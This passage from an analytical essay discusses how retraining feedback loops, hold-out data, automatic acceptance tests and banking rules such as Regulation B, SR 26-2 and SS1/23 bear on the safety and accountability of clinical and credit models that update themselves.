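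They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, *γ* is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* is how quickly the error's slope can change as the model or the data change. Retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak compared with how strongly the data determine the best model. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most *εβ*/*γ* of what it was. If that ratio is one-half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

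The hospital's alert breaks the condition because a tiny change in the model has a large effect on the data. Lowering the estimated risk from 26% to 24% stops the treatment entirely. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever between predictions of one and zero.

A gradual response can make retraining settle, but not necessarily on a good model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where doctors treat more intensively as the predicted risk rises. Suppose that treatment increases in proportion to the prediction and reaches full strength at 60%. Then

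actual risk = 50% − ⅔ × predicted risk.

A first prediction of 50% leads to strong treatment, which lowers the actual risk to about 17%. The retrained model predicts 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. Further rounds of retraining bring the risk to 24%, then 34%, and it gradually settles at 30%. At that point the prediction matches the actual risk and retraining changes nothing, but the patient receives half-strength treatment and faces three times the risk they would under full treatment. The patient was safer after the first prediction, with a risk of about 17%, even though that prediction was far too high.

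*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a simulated recommendation system. Each recommendation made users more likely to respond as predicted. The system started with no bias, but with retraining, its estimates of users' real interests settled at an error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A child who once clicked on a video could keep getting similar ones without being interested in them.

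*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. If the outcome also depends on something the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality, engineers can make retraining converge by penalizing large predictions heavily enough. When the model's influence is the same for everyone, the resulting predictions are in the right order but the wrong size. When its influence varies from person to person, as a treatment's effect usually does, the order can be wrong too.

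Aiming for low error isn't safe either. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model may not have the lowest error, because another model might make outcomes easier to predict. For example, a lender could improve its predictions by charging some borrowers so much that they would almost certainly default.

### Clean data, and who pays for it

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose hiding the risk score from doctors for a randomly chosen hold-out group of patients. These patients get usual care, and the hospital retrains the model only on their results. The hospital can't simply use patients who had a score but went untreated, since doctors may have decided not to treat them because they looked well.

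In the example with 1,000 patients, about 30 people in a hold-out group of 100 would deteriorate instead of 10, so the hospital would accept 20 extra deteriorations to learn the true risk. There is still an 11% chance that fewer than 25 of the 100 would deteriorate, and the retrained model would then wrongly stop the alerts for everyone. Holding out 300 patients cuts that chance to under 3% but causes 60 extra deteriorations. Counting both the harm within the hold-out group and the risk of wrongly stopping the alerts, the smaller group leads to about 40 extra deteriorations and the larger one to about 63. Retraining without a hold-out group leads to an average of 100 a year.

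The case for holding out any patients depends on drift, because if the patients stayed the same, the original model could be kept at no extra cost. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that the true risk keeps changing, and prove that the total cost of well-chosen hold-out groups then grows no faster than *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the size of the population. With a thousand times as many patients, the cost would be at most about a hundred times as high. They argue that not holding patients out can be unethical, because everyone would then get an inaccurate score.

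That argument is about the population, but a doctor owes care to each patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose which patients go without a risk score. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but asking for their consent would probably bias the sample. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but attracts an unrepresentative group. Choosing whole hospitals or districts lets each doctor treat all her patients alike, but care then differs from place to place. If going without a score could seriously harm a patient, withholding it may be wrong even with the patient's consent.

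Ansari and colleagues add that withholding becomes harder to defend once the software is part of standard care. A hospital therefore has a better chance of collecting clean data when it first introduces an alert, while it is still unsure whether the alert helps.

Online learning makes the ethical problem permanent, because the learner, like the toothbrushing app, must sometimes take an action that it estimates to be worse. In a clinical trial, real uncertainty about which treatment is better justifies assigning patients at random. An online learner may start with that much uncertainty, but as evidence builds up, each further experiment more clearly sacrifices one patient's interests to benefit later patients. If conditions keep changing, the learner has to keep experimenting.

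Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept random recommendations, because two similar patients might get different advice. A hospital could limit the harm by randomising recommendations only for patients close to the alert threshold, where the choice is least clear, but it would learn nothing about the sickest patients.

A lender experiments by making loans it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends to 100 randomly chosen self-employed applicants and expects to lose $15,000. If 92 repay, it makes $6,000, raises its estimate of repayment to 91% and starts approving the group. The eight who default may be left with debts and a damaged credit record, and there would have been about 15 of them if the original estimate had been right. I think this experiment is easier to justify than withholding a medical alert, provided the loans are small and the terms fair, because the applicants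 asked for the money and most benefit.

Causal adjustment avoids experiments by estimating what would have happened without the treatment. If the hospital knows that treatment prevents two-thirds of deteriorations, it can calculate from the recorded 10% that the untreated risk is 30%. But if it thinks treatment prevents only half, it calculates an untreated risk of 20%, and the alerts stop. Ansari and colleagues' more general method recovered the model's true performance in their simulations. The method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can test its assumption that the records include every factor that influences both treatment and outcome.

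Just adding treatment to the model as another input can make matters worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk and raise its risk estimates for the patients whom treatment has helped.

Any such adjustment also needs a record of what doctors did. An insulin pump logs every dose it gives, but Chislett and colleagues say that recording doctors' responses to a score is often impractical in British healthcare. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) considers a score that predicts emergency admissions. A doctor might respond by lowering a drug dose or treating high blood pressure, and even if she records the change, she may not record whether the score prompted it.

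Hardt's method measures the strength of the loop by comparing successive versions of a model. In the example with gradual treatment, the first three predictions were 50%, 16.7% and 38.9%. The second change is −⅔ times the first, so the loop has a strength of −⅔, and the untreated risk is 16.7% + ⅔ × 50% = 50%. The method doesn't require holding any patients out, but patients must be treated under the distorted 16.7% prediction for a round. It also fails if the patients or their treatment change between versions, as they often do in hospitals.

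### Offline retraining has the same problem and more time to fix it

The hospital's alert would switch off in the same way whether a committee approved each retraining or software installed it automatically. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that feedback loops can arise even when staff review every risk score before acting, because their actions change the outcomes.

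If nobody intervenes, changing how often the hospital retrains doesn't change the total harm either. With weekly retraining and immediate results, the alerts would be off every other week instead of every other year, and just as many patients would deteriorate.

The choice of data does matter. Adam and colleagues compared ways of updating their model and found that false predictions of death grew fastest with the most typical form of online learning, a single small adjustment based on only the latest data. Fully retraining on all the data did much better. But retraining the same way on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, so an offline team that discards old records to keep up with drift can strengthen the feedback loop. The best remedy they tried was leaving out every patient the model had flagged. In the hospital example, that would keep the alert on, but the model could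 no longer learn whether the flagged patients' risk had changed.

An offline team can look for a feedback loop before releasing a new version. It can ask why the recorded risk of one group fell by two-thirds in the year the alerts began, wait for late results, or compare the records with a hold-out group. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the model flagged a larger share of the patients who died after its release than of those who died before it, which would point to a self-fulfilling loop. Software could run the same check, but someone would have to decide whether a change came from the model, better treatment or different patients.

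The extra time helps only if the team knows what to look for, since the distorted model passes an ordinary test on recent records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worry that US rules allowing updates without fresh approval could let this bias go undetected. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning, but Deman's *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Act leaves a gap for bias that emerges in use. A manufacturer could start to close this gap by stating in its change plan which patients' records it will retrain on and how it will allow for care prompted by the system's alerts.

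## Can automatic tests stop harmful updates?

Even with clean data, a person or a test has to decide whether each update is good enough to install. If an acceptance test using a rule that people set in advance reliably blocked harmful updates, a hospital could update its alert every night without a person approving each version.

In the earlier worked example, a five-day test did better than a flawless month-long review as long as it caught more than half of the bad updates. That result assumes the test never rejects a good update and keeps catching the same share of bad ones as updates pile up, but experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

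### The best of many candidates

Developers usually try many thresholds, prompts or retrained models and keep the one with the highest score, which can make an update look better than it is. Suppose two candidates are exactly as good as the current version, but in a small test each is equally likely to score one point higher or one point lower, independently of the other. Each candidate's expected measured gain is zero. But the better-scoring candidate shows a one-point gain unless both score lower, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected measured gain is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, all of it due to luck. With ten such candidates, at least one looks better than the current version in an average of 1,023 out of 1,024 tests.

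If *G*(*c*) is the measured gain of candidate *c*, the general rule is

E[max *G*(*c*)] ≥ max E[*G*(*c*)].

The left side is the winner's average score. The right side is the highest average that any one candidate would reach over many tests. Statisticians call the difference selection bias, or the winner's curse, and it can grow with the number of candidates. Real candidates are usually similar, so chance affects their scores in similar ways and the bias is smaller than in the example. But software that tunes itself can easily try thousands of candidates. Scoring the winner on new data removes the bias, because that data wasn't used to choose it.

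### Small errors that add up

A useless update can also pass a test on new data by luck. Suppose software proposes 50 useless updates, about a year's worth for a system that updates weekly, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%,

and on average 2.5 get through. Tightening the test to a 0.1% chance per update brings the yearly chance below 5%. But to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size, the team then needs about 2.5 times as much data for each test.

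Losses can accumulate even if the test makes no statistical mistakes, because most tests allow a slightly worse result. A team that accepts a loss of up to one point per update could install ten updates that each lose half a point. The system would then be five points worse than at the start, although every update passed. Britain's bank regulator is similarly concerned about small changes accumulating in banks' models.

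*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep", a term from drug research. A new drug can sometimes be approved if it is not much worse than an existing one. If researchers compare each new drug only with the one before it, the standard treatment can gradually get worse.

One study simulated automatic approval policies for updates to a model judged on sensitivity and specificity. To pass, a new version had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. The policies differed mainly in which earlier versions they compared it with.

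In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates left the model worse on both. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then got worse for ten rounds, better for the next ten, and so on. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Policy | When proposals steadily worsened | When proposals improved, then fell and rose |
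|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version led to a seven-point loss in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original did badly in the second, because the original was so weak that an improved model could lose much of its progress and still pass. The FDA recommends comparing with both, which would probably have worked in these two simulations. But a model that had improved a lot could still decline gradually towards the original's performance.

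The policy in the last row tests each proposal against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. An error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each new test uses some of the budget, and the policy gets that amount back once the test is old enough. A variant gets extra budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, and did about equally well in both simulations.

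Strict testing delays improvements when most updates are good. In a third simulation, developers retrained a model on a growing set of records. Average sensitivity over the run was 92% when every version was approved, about 83% under the strict policy, and 57% for the fixed version. Both updating policies ended at about 95%.

The strict policy's error limit depends on the patients and the data source staying the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, the policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, slightly worse than the 71.2% achieved by never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval policies that control errors while the data shift.

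Feng and colleagues found that even when the patient population stayed the same, their policies couldn't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### Choosing on some records and judging on others

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an apparently better model turns out not to be better. The simple rule in this comparison accepts any update that beats the current model on the validation records, even though developers used those same records to choose it. BRIDGE, the proposed replacement, normally works with 1,800 labelled records in three groups of 600, and has three safeguards:

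- Cross-fitting. The software picks the best candidate on two groups and scores it on the third, then repeats this until each group has served once as the judge.
- A bootstrap bound. The software redraws the combined results at random 20,000 times to estimate how far luck could have moved the gain. It then takes a low estimate, which only 5% of the redraws fall below.
- A margin. The software accepts the update only if that low estimate is above half a percentage point.

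If the update passes, the software chooses again using all 1,800 records and installs the version it picks. The installed version can therefore differ from the candidates the software evaluated.

Sunaryono held back a separate set of records to check the effect of each accepted update. An update counted as a false improvement if it scored worse than the current model on those records or tied with it. Ties count because replacing a working model takes work and carries risk. Since ties are included, not every false improvement is harmful.

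The tests covered 76 real datasets and clinical tasks and 1,400 simulated tasks, in five collections. False improvements made up 12.5–25.6% of the updates accepted under the simple rule and 0–1.7% of those accepted by BRIDGE. Under the simple rule, 38–64% of accepted updates that appeared to gain half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points.

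BRIDGE also rejected many useful updates. It rejected 20% to 66%, depending on the collection, of the updates that the simple rule accepted and that actually gained more than half a point. On 11 datasets not used in its design, BRIDGE accepted about 25 such updates per 100 decisions, while the simple rule accepted about 60.

On those datasets, accepted updates gained an average of 3.9 points under BRIDGE and 1.6 under the simple rule. But the simple rule accepted nearly four times as many updates, so its total gain was about 50% larger than BRIDGE's, even after subtracting the losses from bad updates. A strict test is therefore worth having only where the harm from a bad update considerably outweighs the benefit of a good one. Supporters of fixed versions say this is usually the case in medicine.

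A hospital can get most of BRIDGE's benefit from simpler methods that choose an update and judge it on separate records. Holding out a third of the records for judging gave 1.3% false improvements on the same 11 datasets, compared with 1.1% for BRIDGE, but accepted only about 13 useful updates per 100 decisions. An older statistical test, with the candidate update chosen again in each split of the data, gave 2.3% false improvements and accepted about 30 useful updates per 100 decisions.

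### No false improvements, but four times as many patients flagged

One of the five collections had 12 clinical tasks built from existing records, including mammograms, intensive-care admissions and US health surveys. In the score, called net benefit, one extra true case offset four extra false alarms. The simple rule accepted 2,266 updates, of which 453 were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, none of them a false improvement.

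That result is less certain than it looks. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all 453 false improvements came from two national surveys. When Sunaryono analysed the results by source, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant. The run was also a second attempt. An earlier run on the same tasks used a different score and failed to meet its criterion.

For every 1,000 patients, the updates that BRIDGE accepted found 91 more true cases and added 197 false alarms, raising the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. The chosen score counts a false alarm as a quarter of a true case, so this is a clear improvement of about 42 (91 − 197/4). But the score didn't account for follow-up capacity, and a clinic with appointments for 98 patients might not be able to see 386. Part of the gain came from correcting a threshold that nobody had set for clinical use.

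BRIDGE's low error rate applies to conditions like those in its tests, where the models used tables of data rather than images or free text, and the data did not drift. BRIDGE also evaluates one update at a time and does not limit the total damage from a series of updates. If each accepted update had an independent 1.7% chance of being a false improvement, 50 accepted updates would have a 58% chance of including at least one.

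Testing each new update on the same labelled records would add to the problem, because a fixed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) notes.

### Certifying where an update acts

Another approach checks whether an update changed only what it was meant to change. The FDA's change plans and the EU AI Act both rely on manufacturers describing changes in advance, but an update meant for one kind of question may also alter answers to others. Usama and Qadir developed a test for these unintended changes in language models in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026).

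Before training, the developer commits to a set of inputs on which the model's decisions may change, such as medical questions. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of this set so that nobody can change it later to fit the result. After training, the old and new models answer the same live queries. Every changed decision outside the declared set counts as leakage, and the test certifies that leakage is below a chosen limit. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test only compares the two models.

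Ordinary training methods changed many decisions they weren't meant to change. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 2,000 medical exam questions. The update changed 22% of the model's decisions on medical questions and 10% of its decisions on everything else. Most of the test questions weren't medical, so only a third of the changed decisions were on medical questions. The update would have passed an accuracy test, because accuracy outside medicine rose by about a point, even though 7.7% of the answers there had switched between right and wrong. Across the subject and policy updates they tried, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were in the set that the update was declared to affect.

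Leakage fell when the new model was also trained to match the old one's answers on unlabelled questions in the same format. For the medical update, it fell from 9.9% to as little as 1.4%, and the test certified it as below 5%. But the model lost part of its medical improvement, which had been only two or three points.

If the two models never disagree outside the declared set, 451 queries are enough to certify with 95% confidence that an update's leakage is below 2%, or 172 if the developer fixes the 2% limit in advance. Both figures come from statistical methods designed for checking results continuously. In simulation, a team that recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five queries, and stopped as soon as it met the limit, wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, compared with an intended error rate of 5%.

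The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The audit queries are a random sample of the traffic that the model will serve, and nobody used them to train or choose the update.
- The outputs are clear decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, merely running the unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies, so no update could be certified.
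- The developer audits important groups separately. One update changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its declared set overall, but about nine in ten within one group of questions.

A 5% limit is also loose for a hospital. If an assistant answers 1,000 questions a day outside the declared set, the certificate allows 50 of those answers to change. The limits for successive updates add up, so after 20 updates at 5% each, the combined limit reaches 100% and rules out nothing. An update can also change only answers in its declared set and still make the medical answers worse. Usama and Qadir warn against reading "certified" as "safe".

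*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) limits how far an update can change the model's parameters. The method calculates a region around the current parameters in which every model meets a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy, on a task the model has already learned. If training produces a model outside the region, the software moves its parameters to a nearby point inside. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

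The guarantee covers only the old task and the chosen standard. If a hospital's patients had changed, for example, the method could preserve performance on patients the hospital no longer sees. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because a team has only a sample of the old task's data. It also doesn't show whether an update helps with the new task. A region containing only the current model would satisfy the definition but allow no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify. They tested the method on standard image benchmarks, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages.

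### Paying only for the cases that differ

Clinicians' time often limits how large a test can be. *Pay Only for Disagreement* reduces the labelling by skipping cases on which the old and updated versions give the same answer, because those cases can't make either version look better. According to the paper, the two versions agree on 80–99.9% of traffic after a realistic update. If they agree on 98% of 10,000 cases, clinicians need to label only the other 200. If the versions differ on fewer cases than the tolerated rise in errors, the team needs no labels.

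Reviewing only the cases where two versions disagree is an efficient way to show that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. It can't reveal faults that both versions share. If both miss the same kind of heart attack, they agree on those patients, so nobody reviews them. Because each update is tested against the current version, small tolerated losses can also add up over successive updates, a problem called bio-creep.

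### A better model or easier patients?

If a team tests each version on recent patients, both the model and the test patients change with each update. A higher score may mean only that the latest patients were easier to diagnose. Burgon and colleagues propose three measurements to separate the effects of the two changes.

Suppose the old model scored 0.80 on last year's patients and scores 0.70 on this year's. The new model scores 0.74 on last year's patients and 0.78 on this year's. A team that tested each version only on its own year would see a drop from 0.80 to 0.78 and might reject the update.

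- Learning is the difference between the new and old models on this year's patients: 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08.
- Potential is how far the old model's score fell when the patients changed: 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. It indicates how much there was to regain.
- Retention is the new model's score on earlier patients, here 0.74. With several earlier datasets it is a weighted average, in which the older ones count for less.

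The change in the ordinary score is learning minus potential, or −0.02. The update regained most of what the old model had lost, so rejecting it would leave this year's patients with a much worse model. But it also lost six points on patients like last year's. That loss matters only if the hospital still treats such patients, which none of the three numbers measures.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on chest X-rays, simulating changes in the source of the images and the type of X-ray. They used 300 test patients at each step and ran each experiment 25 times. When they froze all but the last layer of the model, its score fell from step to step. Retention stayed steady while learning never reached potential, so the model was failing to adapt rather than forgetting. In a simulation with faster changes, the model scored highest when the test patients were easiest.

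The method helps a team diagnose a change, but it doesn't provide a pass mark or guarantee anything about the next update. It also requires labelled test sets from earlier stages. In the experiments, half the patients at every step had the disease, so the results don't show how the measurements change when a disease becomes more or less common.

### Rare harms need large tests

Every test that measures improvement depends on the right score and trustworthy labels. An AI judge that overlooks missing instructions will overlook them in an acceptance test too. Even correct labels can mislead if the old version's alerts have already changed what happened to patients.

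Even a test with perfect labels may include too few of the cases that matter. If 5% of BRIDGE's 1,800 records are true cases, it has 90, not many more than the 72 needed to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points. An update could improve the overall score by a point while missing more of the sickest patients.

A test can miss severe errors because they are rare. If a test of 1,000 patients finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. A team needs to test about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of an error that affects one patient in 10,000.

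If an update doubled the rate of such an error from one to two in 10,000 patients, the team would need about 185,000 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate. At 1,000 patients a week, the hospital in this example would take about seven years to treat both groups. Running both versions on the same patients would reduce the number needed, but someone would still have to work out which differences between the versions' outputs could have caused harm.

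Hospitals can pool their records to test an update on more patients, as a device manufacturer might before a planned release. Pooling is harder for a system that retunes itself to one hospital every night. If the invented hospital tested each night's update only on that day's new patients, the test would include about six who deteriorated.

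## Banks: keeping credit and trading decisions explainable when models change

An acceptance test can stop a bad update from going live, but it does not help applicants whom an earlier version rejected. A bank may have to explain a refused loan months later, after the model that scored the applicant has changed many times. The dispute in banking is over whether the bank can still explain that decision and answer for it.

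To explain a refusal, a lender has to identify the facts that counted against the applicant, and good records are enough for that. To take responsibility for the refusal, someone at the lender has to show that the model was fit to decide the case that day, and make amends if it wasn't. Records can't show that the model was fit if nobody had examined the version that was running.

### One refusal, two sets of reasons

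Suppose a lender's model gives points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 500. The model retunes itself every night. In March an applicant scores 420, and the lender refuses her. When she asks for the reasons in May, the latest version also gives her 420 points.

The lender picks its reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the biggest shortfalls. US rules allow this method, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

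| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Her points in March | Her points in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 130 | 90 (40 short) | 115 (15 short) |
| Length of credit history | 135 | 110 (25 short) | 110 (25 short) |
| Time in current job | 105 | 95 (10 short) | 70 (35 short) |
| Income compared with debts | 130 | 125 (5 short) | 125 (5 short) |
| Total | 500 | 420 | 420 |

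In March, her card balances lowered her score the most. If staff explain the refusal by running her application through the May version, the letter will list her short time in the job as the main reason and may not mention the cards. Her total score is the same in both months, so comparing totals wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Even with an accurate letter, she will gain less than she expected if she pays off her cards and applies again in May, because the model now puts more weight on her job. Refused applicants usually want to know what to change, and the true reasons for an old decision become worse advice as the model changes.

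To reconstruct the March decision, the lender needs:

- the version of the model that scored her, with its pass mark and any separate rules that can refuse an applicant
- her data as the lender had it in March, since her credit report will have changed
- the averages for people who just passed, which shift with both the model and the applicants
- the method for choosing reasons, and a copy of whatever the lender told her.

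A lender can more simply get the refusal letter right by working out the reasons at the moment of refusal and storing them, so that it doesn't need the old model to write the letter. But without the old model, it can't investigate a complaint that the stored reasons were wrong, or that the lender approved another applicant with nearly the same record.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

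The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can give its reasons then or tell her she has a right to them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to reply, so a model that updates every night could change 90 times between the refusal and the explanation.

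The reasons must be specific, and "you didn't reach the qualifying score" isn't enough. The CFPB's commentary requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, without omitting any principal factor. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

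This duty is narrower than full explainability. A lender with a complicated model can meet it by identifying the few inputs that mattered most, and some lenders use software that estimates each input's contribution after the decision. But the software has to examine the model version that made the decision, or it will produce the wrong letter from the May model.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling applicants the decision. A model that updates nightly goes through about 760 versions in that time. Many credit models are small enough for a lender to store every version, but finding someone to examine them all is much harder. The work of review is therefore a much stronger argument against self-tuning than the cost of storage.

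In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a circular on how this duty applies to refusals based on complex algorithms, as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular had told lenders that they couldn't excuse a breach by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. The CFPB said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC (2025), a publisher of guides for consumer lawyers, explains how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

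Regulation B and its official commentary remain in force. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) affects the duty to give reasons. One change, in effect since 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others. Lenders therefore have less reason under this regulation to check whether a self-tuning model has gradually started refusing more women, for example. Each woman would still get an accurate letter about her own application, but none of the letters would reveal the pattern.

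### What banks told US regulators in 2021

In a reply to US regulators, the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large US banks, said that banks made relatively limited use of "dynamic updating", the regulators' term for models that update on their own. Banks mostly used such models for marketing and customer interaction, such as learning from clicks which web page to show a customer, or learning how customers were responding to a new digital product. Banks did not use them for credit origination, the decision to grant a loan, because they needed to understand its inputs and outputs.

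The Institute also thought that few applications would benefit from automatic retraining. This makes sense for lending, because repayment results arrive too slowly to guide a nightly update. The Institute added that frequent updates may miss relationships that develop slowly.

It listed controls that banks may apply to the self-updating models they do have:

- Planned retraining. Developers set out in advance when the model will retrain and which data sources, techniques and inputs may change, and the bank reviews this plan when it validates the model. The plan resembles the change plans for medical devices, except that no regulator has to authorise it.
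- Change logs. Developers record every change to the model. The Institute conceded that this can be a burden when the model changes constantly.
- Alerts. Developers simulate how far the model's settings and outputs should drift, then set thresholds beyond which someone has to review it.
- Rollback. The bank can return the model to a state that it has already approved.
- Tests for unreported updates. Staff check periodically whether the model has changed without anyone recording it.

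The hypothetical lender's staff could use a log to find the March version. Rolling back to an earlier version would help later applicants more than past ones. If a faulty version ran for ten days at 200 decisions a day, staff would still have to recheck 2,000 decisions, and they could find them only if the lender had recorded the version used for each one. The Institute also acknowledged that banks find it hard to define which changes are "material" enough to require fresh validation.

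The letter is weak evidence of how well these controls work. Most of the list describes what banks "may" do, without figures for how many do it. The Institute was also arguing that regulators needed no new rules for AI, and it asked them to consider ways of encouraging self-updating models.

Marketing can also be a risky use. A model that learns which customers respond to loan offers may stop showing them to some people who would have qualified. Those people haven't applied for anything, so they don't get a refusal letter with reasons they could dispute.

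Later public accounts describe more use of AI in lending but don't establish whether the models tune themselves. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported that some banks were using sophisticated models to improve credit decisions and detect fraud in real time, according to RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). A bank could do both with models that stay fixed while in use. The 2021 letter is therefore best read as a historical record, and it is unclear whether banks still keep self-tuning out of loan decisions.

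### US guidance: validate before first use

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. It followed the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks trusted complex models that underestimated how badly markets could perform under stress. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

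Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may start sooner, but it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people involved about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with actual outcomes and checks whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less reliable. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may adjust or rebuild it.

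However, if a bank validates a credit model before its first use in January and then lets it retune itself every night, the model could be very different by December. SR 26-2 makes the timing of further validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes, but it sets no threshold, so each bank decides when to revalidate.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. Experts can challenge the updating method in advance and the results afterwards, but they can't realistically challenge each night's version of the model before the bank uses it to refuse people credit.

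SR 26-2 is not binding. A bank that departs from it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank could therefore let a credit model tune itself without breaking any rule in SR 26-2, but it would still have to send every refused applicant accurate reasons.

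The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to an ordinary credit-scoring model that retrains itself but not to a loan assistant built on a language model. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects to removing it for them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems. It also asks whether a bank can name the person, rather than the committee, who is accountable for each agent it runs.

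The agencies promised to ask the industry about AI, including generative models and agents, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

The OCC partly filled the gap on its own on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents (OCC, 2026). The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, but means the same technologies. It bases controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

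Under the OCC's framework, examiners should expect constant change. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after any material change, and may adapt its validation to how fast the system changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

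The framework also distinguishes between people who approve each output before the bank acts on it and people who monitor the system and can intervene. Both kinds of oversight concern what the system does, so neither ensures that anyone has approved a change to the system itself. For example, a loan officer could sign every refusal for a year without knowing that the model had changed 250 times.

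Examiners have become more active even without binding rules. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for its examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The state examiners' questions could matter more than SR 26-2 to small banks below its $30 billion mark.

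### Small changes that add up: the British approach

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) addresses self-tuning more directly. Its supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers every model those firms use in business decisions, whatever the technology, and unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative AI.

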